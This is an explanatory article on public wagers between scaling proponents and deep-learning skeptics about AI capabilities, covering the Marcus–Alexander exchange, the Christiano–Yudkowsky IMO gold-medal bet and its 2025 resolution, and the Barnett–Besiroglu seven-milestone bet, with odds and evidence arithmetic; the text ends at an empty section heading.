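# Public bets on AI capabilities between scaling proponents and deep-learning skeptics since 2021

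## The dispute over scaling and how a bet tests it

Most current AI systems use deep learning, in which a program with many layers of simple numerical units adjusts its internal values, or parameters, until its outputs fit many examples. Since late 2021, researchers, economists and bloggers have publicly bet against each other, usually for money, on what such systems could do by a given date. The bets cover contest mathematics, image generation, university exams, household robots and the growth of the world economy.

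Many of the bets stem from a disagreement about scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, which makes the GPT language models, reported in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that a model's error in predicting the next word of a text falls as a power law in the size of the model, the amount of training data and the amount of computing. This means that each tenfold increase in one of these cuts the error by roughly the same proportion. Scaling proponents expect larger models, more data and more computing, with ordinary engineering, to remove most of the failures of current AI. Deep-learning skeptics expect some of those failures to last until someone builds AI on different principles.

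### The skeptics' claim

The best-known skeptic is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University. He set out his general case in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay published in Nautilus in March 2022. He argued that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, so steady improvement in prediction doesn't guarantee improvement in understanding. He also argued that the scaling laws are only observations, like Moore's law in chip production, which held for decades and then arguably slowed. He pointed to research on models larger than GPT-3 in which gains had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed combining deep learning with the symbol manipulation of older software, where a rule such as x = y + 2 works for any y, even one unlike earlier cases.

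That spring he found a cleaner example in OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen, which turn written prompts into pictures. Both could draw an astronaut riding a horse, but in *Horse rides astronaut* Marcus showed four failed attempts by Imagen to draw a horse riding an astronaut. Defenders of the system suggested that it had the wrong training set, or that it had learned enough common sense to reject the request. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, got Imagen to produce the picture by wording the prompt differently. Marcus concluded that Imagen could draw the scene, so the fault had to lie in how it turned the sentence into an image. He suspected that even the correct pictures of an astronaut on a horse relied more on something like keyword matching than on grammar. He thought the system lacked compositionality, the ability to build or understand a whole from its parts and their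 relations, such as which of the two is on top.

This is a good argument about Imagen. There is less support for the further claim that the whole approach is at fault. Marcus reasoned that these systems take in a phrase as a string rather than as the kind of tree linguists draw, and that no stage of the process builds such a tree. But a network might form structure that its designers never wrote in, and the dispute is about whether a bigger one would. Marcus acknowledged that Google had given him no access and that he was working from examples in the company's paper and on the internet.

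### The exchange of June 2022

Scott Alexander tried the same systems because he wanted designs for stained-glass windows. He reported on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, that DALL-E 2 could not keep style separate from subject. When he put a reindeer beside the astronomer Tycho Brahe, Brahe came out dressed as Santa Claus. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would solve most such problems, perhaps within months. Vitor, a commenter on the blog, replied that the problem was fundamental to the technology, which had no internal model of the world. He thought truly solving it was "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a general intelligence. The two agreed to bet on five image prompts.

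Alexander gave his reasons in *My Bet: AI Size Solves Flubs*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He described a cycle in which a laboratory releases an impressive system and somebody, usually Marcus, lists trivial tasks that it fails and concludes that they need true intelligence. A year or two later, a bigger system of the same kind does those tasks, and the critics look for harder ones. To check this, Alexander took nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in a January 2020 article by Marcus and ran them on the newest version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. For example, GPT-2 had answered that two trophies plus another trophy made five, while the newer model answered three. Of six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, he credited the newer version with four and a half. He also tried a similar example alongside each GPT-2 prompt, in case OpenAI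 had included Marcus's own examples in the training data. Any bet on a fixed test has to account for this problem, which is called data contamination.

Marcus replied a day later in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* He conceded that, for any given example, a right answer had become more likely. But he saw "zero qualitative change", since the kinds of failure that he and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had identified in 2020, including failures of physical and social reasoning, all remained. Davis objected that Alexander had retested only the questions that the older model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that only the newer model got wrong. Testing this way can greatly exaggerate progress. If two equally good models each answer a random half of the questions correctly, the second will get about half of the first one's failures right, which looks like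 an improvement from 0% to 50%. When Davis ran the whole set of 2020 questions, he found a smaller gain than Alexander had, and some questions on which the newer model did worse. This weakens Alexander's second tally more than his general point, since Marcus accepted that GPT-3 was better than GPT-2.

Marcus then proposed a bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access to GPT-4 and it was basically the same design with more data. Alexander declined in a second Astral Codex Ten essay because he expected them to succeed. Both men thus expected many of the old failures to disappear and new ones to turn up, so a bet on either outcome could not have distinguished between their theories.

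Marcus and Alexander disagreed about what a model's failures mean. Marcus took them as a sign that the model lacks an understanding of how the world works, which he thought more text would not supply. Alexander thought they could equally reflect a low level of an ability that improves gradually. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion, and he put the human brain at 100 trillion, a figure he himself called irresponsible. He asked why, if each increase in size brought better reasoning, the improvement should stop short of the human level. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether she had a world-model. One child's score is only an illustration, and Alexander himself was "close to 50-50" on whether world-modeling would emerge from scale. He wrote the best-known defense of scaling in this exchange but was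 not quite a scaling proponent; he objected to Marcus's certainty. Marcus replied in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that he had claimed to have evidence, never proof.

Alexander and Marcus did put probabilities on their views. Alexander gave a 40% chance that the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability) would arrive without another paradigm shift, and a 66% chance that it would descend from deep learning without a shift towards the symbolic systems that Marcus favored. Marcus gave a 90% chance that a paradigm shift would be needed and an 80% chance that symbols would be needed, and he accepted both forecasts as bets. He compared his 80% with 34% for Alexander, which is 100% minus Alexander's 66%. But that 34% includes the 10% that Alexander gave to an AGI with no important descent from deep learning, so his figure for symbols could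 have been as low as 24%. Neither forecast had a stake or a date, and neither could be settled until people agreed that AGI had arrived.

In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson (2022), a computer scientist, recalled email exchanges in which Pinker, Davis, Marcus and Douglas Hofstadter were on the whole more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Aaronson asked Marcus to name tasks that even a GPT-10 would fail without new ideas. Marcus's examples were reading whole novels or watching whole films and then answering subtle questions about the characters.

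Even a bet on a named task may not settle why a system succeeded. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) criticized "pure scaling", the idea that more data and more chips are enough by themselves to reach AGI, but he allowed that scale might be part of the solution. If a system passes a test after its makers have both enlarged it and changed how they train it, each camp can claim the result as evidence for its view.

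### Who the bettors were

Many of the people who did agree on terms were arguing about something other than scaling. Marcus, Vitor and Bryan Caplan doubted the technology. Marcus had already offered to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AGI would not arrive by 2029. Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, reasons from base rates rather than from a theory of neural networks. In *AI Bet!*, he estimates that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he compares AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. A person can believe all of that and still expect deep learning to succeed eventually, so Caplan, who doubts the promises made for new technologies, is only loosely a deep-learning skeptic.

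Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both work on the dangers of advanced AI, were not skeptics in either sense. Christiano expected progress to be fairly smooth, while Yudkowsky expected it to become more jagged as AI grew more powerful and thought it was hard to predict. They bet on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest of six problems for school students, with Christiano betting that AI would not succeed by a set date. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote that both were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems, and he gave a 25% chance to transformative AI by 2040.

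In April 2022 someone claimed in an online post that there was a better than 30% chance of AI reaching extremely dangerous levels of capability within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against this in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which made them look like skeptics. Barnett, speaking for himself, said he saw a huge gap between doing well on a handful of benchmarks, the field's standard tests, and reshaping the economy. He expected AI to transform the world only once it could automate a wide range of labor. But in a later bet against Caplan, Barnett took the side more confident in AI.

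### What the odds reveal

A public bet needs a claim, a deadline, odds, a judge and a resolution criterion, which is the written condition that determines who wins. Both sides must be able to accept the criterion without first agreeing on a theory, so people bet on medals and exam grades rather than on "understanding".

Whether a bet is worth taking depends on its odds and on how likely the bettor thinks the event is. Suppose Ana stakes $30 to win $90 from her counterparty, Ben, if a robot folds a basket of laundry unaided by New Year's Day. If the probability of this is p, Ana's average gain in dollars is 90p − 30(1 − p), which is zero when p is 30/120, or 25%. In general, someone who stakes a to win b breaks even when pb = (1 − p)a, so the break-even probability is a/(a + b). On money alone, Ana should take the bet if she thinks the robot's chance is above 25%, and Ben should take it if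 he thinks the chance is below that.

Their bet sets a minimum for the probability she gives the robot and a maximum for his, but it doesn't reveal either exact number. Ana may be nearly certain of the robot, or she may give it 26% and expect to lose. Barnett took a version of his own bet, with a 2030 deadline, that he thought he would probably lose, because at his odds he needed only a one-in-four chance of winning to come out ahead on average. Refusals are even harder to interpret. On Barnett's terms, a counterparty had to stake three dollars to win one, so only someone at least 75% sure of winning had reason to accept. One reader pointed out that a person could hold the original 30% view and still reasonably decline.

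A long delay before settlement loosens the bound further. In January 2017, Caplan agreed to pay Yudkowsky $100 immediately, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if hostile or indifferent AI had not ended the world before 2030 (Caplan 2017). Paying first avoids the problem that nobody can collect winnings after the world ends. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky breaks even if he thinks that outcome is 50% likely. But he also has the use of the money for thirteen years. If he could earn 3% a year above inflation, his break-even probability drops to about 27%, and at about 5.5%, which would double the money, it drops to zero. Some bettors also have little interest in the money. A reader who accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's offer said that he wanted to convince people he took his beliefs seriously, and that the sum would not much change how he lived.

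When both parties state their probabilities, and not just their odds, an onlooker can measure how much the result favors one over the other. The measure, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities they gave to what happened. If Ana gave the robot a 40% chance of folding the laundry and Ben gave it 20%, then a success has a ratio of 2 and earns Ana one bit. An onlooker who had trusted them equally would now favor her two to one. If the robot fails, which Ben gave 80% and Ana 60%, the ratio is 4/3 and Ben earns about 0.4 of a bit. The less likely both parties thought an event was, the less an onlooker learns when it doesn't happen.

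Christiano applied this measure to his bet with Yudkowsky. If an AI won an IMO gold medal by the deadline, Yudkowsky would earn one bit; otherwise, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit. Christiano at first said that one bit should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own. A commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was closer to right, and Christiano largely agreed, saying that the bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people really wanted to know whose picture of AI was right. He would have preferred a larger portfolio of bets, but the two had tried and failed to identify other clear disagreements.

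## The Christiano–Yudkowsky bet on an IMO gold medal

Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet grew out of an argument about how suddenly AI would transform the world. In September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on *Takeoff Speeds*, an essay Christiano had published in 2018, and the two then debated it. They published the transcript that November (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) and began discussing the Olympiad in the comments below it.

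### Smooth progress or jumps

Christiano expected a "slow takeoff," by which he meant that world output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He argued that before anyone had an incredibly intelligent AI, someone would probably have a slightly worse one that already sped up growth almost as much. AI would therefore have very large effects before it had overwhelming ones.

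Yudkowsky accepted that there would be precursors but doubted that they would have much effect. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's technology but less than 10% of the human impact on the environment. He said that DeepMind's AlphaGo contained little that was new but still broke the trend in how well computers played Go. He mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds.

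Christiano replied to the chimpanzee argument that natural selection did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers will try to make AI useful at every stage, so its usefulness should rise more steadily. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. He said that if engineering differs from evolution, the usefulness of AI may follow a different curve, but it doesn't follow that the curve is smooth.

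Both men took deep learning seriously, but they disagreed about how well scaling trends could forecast its progress. Christiano said GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's, since its performance had stayed on the trends set by earlier models. Yudkowsky replied that a smooth benchmark trend doesn't show when a model will become useful for something new, which is what people want to know.

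This made it hard to find a bet. Christiano expected few surprises, while Yudkowsky expected some without claiming to know which. Christiano suggested collecting five events that he considered 5% likely and Yudkowsky considered 20% likely. If none happened, the likelihood ratio in Christiano's favor would be (0.95/0.80)⁵, or about 2.4, which is 1.2 bits of evidence. Yudkowsky eventually offered theorem proving as an area where he might be more optimistic than Christiano, at least about impressive demonstrations that made no money.

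### How Christiano moved from 1% to 8%

Christiano first said that the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed contest to build an AI that wins an IMO gold medal under set rules, was "significantly more than 5 years away". He was extrapolating roughly from published results, such as those of GPT-f, an OpenAI theorem prover. He guessed that in five years programs would solve about 10% of the problems shortlisted for the Olympiad, excluding geometry and three-variable inequalities, which machines can often solve by routine calculation.

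Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised at all if an AI met the challenge in 2024. He thought the field might need just one more key idea, comparable to the search method that had made AlphaGo possible. Christiano put the probability of that outcome at about 1%, then raised it to perhaps 2%, and gave less than 4% for the end of 2025. Another participant mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus gave about 8% by 2025. Yudkowsky responded with "at least 16%".

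Christiano had been relying on memories of the 2008 Olympiad, which he attended. When he looked up recent problems and medal thresholds, he found that he had underestimated how often solving four of the six problems was enough for gold. Of the ten contests from 2011 to 2020, he could imagine a very impressive theorem prover winning gold in two. Gold looked tough but possible in four and unlikely in the remaining four. A program would also get several yearly attempts and need only one favorable set of problems. He raised his probability for a gold medal to 8% and kept 4% for the harder feat of solving the hardest problem.

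Although no AI system had improved, the gap between the two forecasts shrank within a week from at least a factor of four to a factor of two because one of the forecasters had read some old exam papers.

Yudkowsky also asked how much a quick success would count against Christiano's view. He could imagine Christiano explaining afterwards that the earlier systems had been small and cheap, so a jump was to be expected once somebody spent more. Christiano agreed that his forecast did not follow easily from any trend line, because nobody can extend a trend that far from so early a point. He called it a stress test of other parts of his model. They had found an event they disagreed about, but it bore only loosely on their original disagreement.

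Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for better bets. Yudkowsky thought the world economy was more likely to double in four years before the end of the world on Christiano's view than on his own. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth but noticed that Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world ended. Any payment would therefore have to come just before the end, under somewhat arbitrary conditions.

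### The terms

In February 2022 OpenAI announced a prover that had solved some olympiad problems, and Christiano responded by restating the forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He and Yudkowsky had estimated the probability that an AI made before the contest would be able to win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, "under time controls etc. of grand challenge". Christiano put it below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%.

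The Grand Challenge gives an AI the same time as a human contestant, 4.5 hours for each day's three problems. A proof earns all seven points or none. The AI must also be open-source and public before the first day of the contest. Yudkowsky called this last rule a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said he was forecasting only the technical capability, and Christiano didn't care about it either. The Challenge's problems and proofs are written in a formal language, so a computer can check every step. In *AI Math Olympiad Prize*, a chat among users of the formal language Lean, Renshaw and Topaz (2023) noted this as a big difference from a newer prize with a $10 million fund, for which an AI reads and writes ordinary mathematical prose. Christiano did not specify in his post which kind of proof would count.

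For the 4% forecast, he would have preferred to choose the hardest problem after seeing the exam, but thought it better to commit to a procedure. He would count problem 6 as the hardest by default. He would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement).

Readers with competition experience challenged Christiano's 4% estimate from both directions. One pointed out that some problems in the hardest slots are easy for machines. For example, Problem 3 in 2005 has a one-line proof if somebody has already programmed the right algebraic routine. Christiano conceded the point. He estimated that there might be a 10% chance of such a problem appearing in four contests and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it. That gives a 5% chance from such problems alone, which is higher than his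 4%.

Another reader, who had served on the jury of a contest he described as harder than the IMO, thought gold was by far the easier of the two feats. He noted that a program with specialized methods for geometry, equations in whole numbers and functional equations might have solved the first five problems in 2015, scoring 35 points, while still being far from solving problem 6, which was combinatorics.

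### The scoring

The two men staked credit rather than money. Christiano emailed Yudkowsky and invited him to name a forecast higher than 16%, then treated Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%. He suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than a factor of two in credit if an AI won gold. If Yudkowsky did want that, Christiano wanted more credit for himself if no AI won.

Yudkowsky would earn one bit, or log₂(16/8), from a gold medal, and Christiano would otherwise earn an eighth of a bit, or log₂(92/84), which is about 0.13. Christiano would have to win almost eight times to make up for one loss. This difference doesn't make the terms unfair, since Christiano thought his own side more than eleven times as likely to win. By his figures, he could expect to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or 0.04 of a bit. By Yudkowsky's figures, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.05. So neither man expected to learn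 much from the bet, and it became informative only because the outcome both thought unlikely happened.

A reader who had set up a play-money market on the question converted the bits into stakes. If both men start with 1,000 units and bet at nine to one, Christiano stakes 333 and Yudkowsky 37. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky ends up with twice as much as Christiano, and otherwise Christiano ends up about 8% ahead.

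The commenter who thought one bit of evidence was far too much for onlookers also said that a gold medal in 2022 should count for more than one in 2025, a difference that a yes-or-no bet doesn't capture. Christiano moved his advice about doubling Yudkowsky's weight into a footnote but kept the bit as a score. The arithmetic is sound, but an onlooker who already knows both men's other work has less reason to use it.

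Christiano also wrote down in advance how the result would change his own views. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. If the AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, both would rise by less. He gave silver or bronze about a 20% chance, and neither would change his estimates.

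### The silver-level result of 2024

On 25 July 2024, Google DeepMind announced that two of its systems had together solved four of that year's six problems. They scored 28 points out of 42, one point below the threshold for gold. AlphaProof, which searches for formal proofs in Lean, solved two algebra problems and one in number theory. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved either of the two combinatorics problems.

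According to DeepMind's account, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, people first translated the problems into formal language by hand. The systems then solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others, while contestants get 4.5 hours for three problems. Some readers suspected that the translators had given AlphaProof the answers, because the formal statement of problem 6 contained the number that contestants had to find. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who assessed the solutions for DeepMind, explained that AlphaProof had found the number itself by generating several hundred guesses, eliminating most of them with simple counterexamples and working on the few that remained.

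This result did not win the bet for either side, because it was a silver and exceeded the time limit. The bet's terms allowed no partial credit, so a gold would have required a fifth complete solution.

For the forecast about the hardest problem, Christiano's rule picked problem 3, which AlphaProof failed, because problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics. AlphaProof did solve problem 6, which only five human contestants managed. The exception arguably served its purpose. Christiano had listed functional equations, such as problem 6, among the types of problem that machines can find easy, and *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes AlphaProof's solution to problem 6 as brute force.

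### The gold-level results of July 2025

OpenAI announced a gold-level score on Saturday, 19 July 2025, and Google DeepMind announced one the following Monday. Each system solved problems 1 to 5 and missed problem 6, for a score of 35 points, exactly the threshold for gold. The blog survey *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) collects both companies' statements and reactions to them.

According to OpenAI's statement, which also appears in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), its experimental language model read the official problems and wrote proofs in ordinary prose during two 4.5-hour sessions, without tools or internet access. Three former IMO medalists graded each proof independently and then agreed on a score. OpenAI said it had used general-purpose reinforcement learning (training by reward) and more computing while the model worked on an answer, with no method specific to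 the Olympiad. Alexander Wei, who led the project, recalled predicting in 2021 that AI would score 30% on MATH, a much easier test, by July 2025, and thinking everyone else was too optimistic.

Google used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, which explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them. Google trained it on problem-solving and theorem-proving data and gave it a collection of good solutions to earlier problems, along with general hints on how to approach the Olympiad. It also wrote in prose and kept to the 4.5-hour limit. The Olympiad's own coordinators graded its work, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. *IMO 2024 and 2025* (Chen, 2025), which draws on Chen's own work as a coordinator, explains that coordinators mark against a scheme drawn up before the exam. Google's result therefore has better support than OpenAI's, although OpenAI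 published its proofs for anyone to check.

Ernest Davis, who had helped Marcus collect GPT-3's failures, said Google's proofs were smooth enough to paste into a textbook. OpenAI's reminded him of an unpractised speaker who keeps muttering that he is on the right track.

The mathematician Terence Tao was more cautious about the scores, pointing out that students who might not reliably reach bronze could reach gold if their team leader gave them more time, let them work together, hinted at good approaches or submitted only the best of six attempts. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed before the contest. This is a strong objection to ranking one company's model against another's or against the students, but a weaker one to the claim that an AI can solve such problems at all. As *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* notes, almost any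 ordinary high school student would still score zero with nearly all of that help.

Under Christiano's rule, problem 6 counts as the hardest of 2025 because it is a combinatorics problem, so neither exception applies. It asked for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025-by-2025 grid while leaving exactly one square bare in every row and every column. Both systems missed it. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* reports that OpenAI's model responded that it could not solve the problem. On these two results, Christiano lost his forecast on the gold medal, which he gave an 8% chance, and won his forecast on the hardest problem, which he gave 4%. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so Christiano earned no bits for that forecast.

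The score also matches the jury member's example from 2015, with five problems solved for 35 points and a combinatorics problem left over. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the contest revealed little about progress because the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. If so, a slightly different exam could have made a gold much more informative. It could also have left the same systems without a gold, which would have reversed the outcome of the bet.

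That argument addresses the difficulty of the problems but not the change in method since 2024, when DeepMind needed human translators, formal proofs and up to three days. The newer systems still may not show that scale is enough, because both companies also changed how they trained their models.

### Which version of the bet applied

In 2021 Yudkowsky spoke of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025" and suggested testing it on past Olympiad problems that the AI had not seen in training. Christiano's post required an AI built before the contest. Traders in *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Manifold's play-money market on the bet, argued over whether OpenAI's o3 model could settle it by solving the 2024 problems after the fact. Some thought this was fair if the model had never seen the problems, while others replied that you could only be sure of that if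 the AI was built before the exam. Christiano told them on Manifold that he would judge by the 2025 contest alone.

Before that contest he also set out his conditions for conceding. He would accept proofs in either formal language or prose. People could translate a problem into formal language, but not in a way that made it easier or supplied the answer. The system had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours and submit one final proof per problem, with no partial credit. By "built before the IMO" he meant that the software and computers existed and someone had already chosen which system to enter. A company could not make a hundred full attempts and report the best, but a system could divide its computing among a hundred approaches if an automatic rule chose between them. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and would give it the benefit of the doubt on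 late adjustments if its attempt came within a week.

As far as outsiders can check, the July results met these terms. Both systems solved five problems completely, so neither needed partial credit, and both companies announced their results within a week of the exam. The terms explicitly allowed the kind of parallel exploration Google described. The remaining doubt is whether either company made extra attempts it didn't report, and Christiano had said in advance how he would resolve such doubts.

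Christiano thought the looser reading, under which a company could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year, would have raised his forecast to 10%. Yudkowsky's credit would then have been log₂(16/10), or about 0.68 of a bit. Christiano wrote that testing on any past Olympiad was "obviously not what we had in mind" and would have deserved a much higher probability. Yudkowsky's comment about unseen past problems suggests that this was less obvious than Christiano remembered. The ambiguity did not affect how the bet resolved, because an AI that existed before July 2025 also existed by the end of that year.

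The market was to resolve YES if either man acknowledged a success. One trader complained on Manifold that this biased it towards YES, since a single generous concession was enough. After OpenAI's announcement the price rose to 93%, and according to a later comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, the market resolved YES, with Christiano confirming. His confirmation largely answers the complaint, because he was conceding a loss. It also meant that the market could resolve without Yudkowsky ruling on which version he had meant.

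The same result could have been judged differently under another criterion. Struct's *AI wins Math Olympiad in 2025* lists a real-money market that named the Grand Challenge and the newer prize as its sources. YES traded there at a tenth of a cent on the dollar. The Grand Challenge requires an open-source system released before the exam, and neither company had released one. The wording also mattered to Barnett and Besiroglu, who adopted the IMO criterion for their own bet in April 2022.

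Christiano began to explain his error before the 2025 contest. He wrote that his early forecasts were a classic case of overestimating how hard a task is in one's own field, made worse because Yudkowsky had picked the claim he most disagreed with. Christiano had corrected much of the error within the week in 2021. He also wrote that public progress in mathematics since then had been close to the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had mainly feared that a conventional theorem prover would get lucky in a year with a low threshold for gold, and had thought it very unlikely that a language model could do hard, unusual combinatorics. Language models won gold in 2025 without solving the hard combinatorics problem.

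### The $500 bet with Michael Vassar

Early in 2023, a user of the forum LessWrong bet $500 at even odds that an AI would win IMO gold by 2026. Michael Vassar, a former president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, took the other side. The bet's break-even probability was 50%, three times the figure Yudkowsky had given a year earlier.

The terms followed a Metaculus question that required the AI to attempt the most recent Olympiad, which made it less likely that the AI had trained on the problems. The two bettors dropped the question's open-source condition, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to settle any dispute. A reader objected that the AI would still have trained on decades of old contest problems, and others replied that human contestants practice on them too. Under these terms, the LessWrong user wins the bet based on the July 2025 results.

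Yudkowsky's bet rested on his view that language models already had good enough intuition for mathematics but lacked a good search method, like the one DeepMind had built for board games, which would let them improve by checking their own proofs. DeepMind's silver-medal result in 2024 seemed to confirm this, and he wrote that he now seemed very likely to win. The systems that won gold a year later, and with it his bet, did explore many lines of reasoning, but they wrote their proofs in prose, without a formal checker to verify them.

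## The Barnett–Besiroglu bet on seven milestones

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet that no more than one of seven milestones would occur by a deadline. One of the milestones involved the same contest that was the sole subject of Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet.

Barnett and Besiroglu were answering the 30% forecast of extremely dangerous AI in *[RETRACTED] It’s time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). The post's author had spent the week reading new AI papers, including Google's on its PaLM language model. The author wanted the leaders of effective altruism (EA), a movement that funds much of the work on AI risk, to campaign among AI researchers for limits on computing. Barnett and Besiroglu thought the forecast was strongly overstated and worried that the leaders would act hastily. The day after they published their offer, the author withdrew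 the call for an alarm but stood by the probability.

### The terms

Barnett and Besiroglu offered to bet up to $1,000, either at even odds with a deadline of 1 January 2026 or at 3:1 in their favor with a deadline of 1 January 2030. The counterparty would win if at least two of these milestones occurred in time:

| Milestone | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects | A model or group of models scores above 80% in every subject |
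| Training cost | A lab trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ operations, or with computing that would cost $1 billion at cloud prices (self-driving projects excluded) |
| MATH, a set of contest-style problems | A model or group of models averages above 90% without a calculator or running code |
| APPS, a set of programming problems | On more than 80% of the competition-level problems, the first program submitted passes every test |
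| IMO gold | An AI meets Christiano's criteria, and the questions were clearly not in its training data |
| Dishes | A robot loads an ordinary dishwasher, unloads it and stacks the dishes in a cabinet, in less than 120% of the average human time and with errors in under 1% of tests |
| Tesla | Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles |

The detailed rules made some milestones harder to meet than they look. A benchmark score did not count if the test questions had been in the training data. A video of a dish-handling robot counted only if it reported how often the robot failed and let viewers work out the time for at least ten dishes. The driving figures had to come from Tesla and had to include mistakes that a human stepped in to prevent. Barnett and Besiroglu could therefore win a milestone because nobody ran the test or published the result.

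Two people took the bet. Tomás B. staked $500 against Barnett and Besiroglu's $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against their $500 on the 2030 version. Another reader thought he had accepted by replying to the offer, but Barnett told him in 2023 that they had never concluded a bet. Someone else was willing to bet on the 2030 version if a deliberate slowdown by the major labs would void the bet. He wasn't sure, when asked, whether OpenAI's months of testing GPT-4 before its release would count.

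### How seven unlikely events add up

A bet that at most one of seven difficult milestones will occur can look safer than it is. If each milestone independently has a 25% chance, the chance that none occurs is 0.75⁷, or 13.35%, and the chance that exactly one occurs is 7 × 0.25 × 0.75⁶, or 31.15%. That leaves about a 55% chance of at least two, so someone who gave each milestone only a 25% chance should still have expected to lose.

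By the same calculation, the two sides break even on the even-odds bet if each milestone has about a 23% chance of being met by 2026. For the 2030 bet, Helm-Burger needed a 75% chance that at least two would be met, which corresponds to about a 34% chance for each.

The milestones were not independent. MMLU, MATH, APPS and the IMO all test language models or similar systems, and larger training runs would help with all of them. For example, if AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each milestone has a 45% chance if it is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow, each still has a 25% chance overall. But the chance of at least two drops to about 47%, and the chance of none rises from 13% to 36%, because successes tend to come together. In the extreme case where all seven happen or none does, the chance of at least two is only 25%.

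At the probabilities that mattered here, correlation between the milestones favored Barnett and Besiroglu, who bet against them. Correlation can hurt that side when the milestones are very unlikely. If each had only a 2% chance, the chance of at least two would be 0.8% under independence but 2% under perfect correlation. Correlation also meant that a single mistaken belief about language models could make Barnett and Besiroglu wrong about several milestones at once.

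### Did the offer contradict the 30% claim?

Some readers said that a person could hold the 30% view and still decline a bet that required 75%. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so the post's author should give them a probability much higher than 30%. He added that the author could take the 2026 version at even odds.

His reply is right about the direction of the gap but not about its size. The 3:1 bet breaks even at a 75% chance of two milestones. If dangerous AI would certainly bring at least two milestones with it, a person who gives it a 30% chance by 2030 still needs another 45 percentage points from the 70% of futures without dangerous AI. That person should take the bet only if two milestones are at least 64% likely in those futures. Many people could believe in a 30% risk without believing that. The even-odds version is a better test, but its deadline was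 less than four years away, near the start of the author's window of three to seven years.

Barnett and his critics also disagreed about whether dangerous AI would need to pass these tests. He said he would be baffled if AGI were close while there were still no good self-driving cars, no robots that could wash dishes and no AI that could do math word problems. The retracted post described a way this might happen, in which an AI was extremely good at writing software but modeled the physical world not much better than the systems of 2022. According to the post, only the MMLU and APPS milestones seemed likely to be met in that scenario. Those two would have been just enough to win the bet, provided somebody published the scores.

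Other readers had the opposite complaint. One argued that giving such achievements even odds by 2026 was already a short-timelines forecast. Barnett disagreed because he thought AI would pass all of these tests well before AGI arrived. He had chosen benchmarks because they were fairly neutral. People who expected a sudden takeoff would also expect AI to do well on them first, even if it had almost no economic effect by then. This made the bet acceptable to more people, but it also meant that he could lose without giving up much of his view.

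### Betting with people who expect catastrophe

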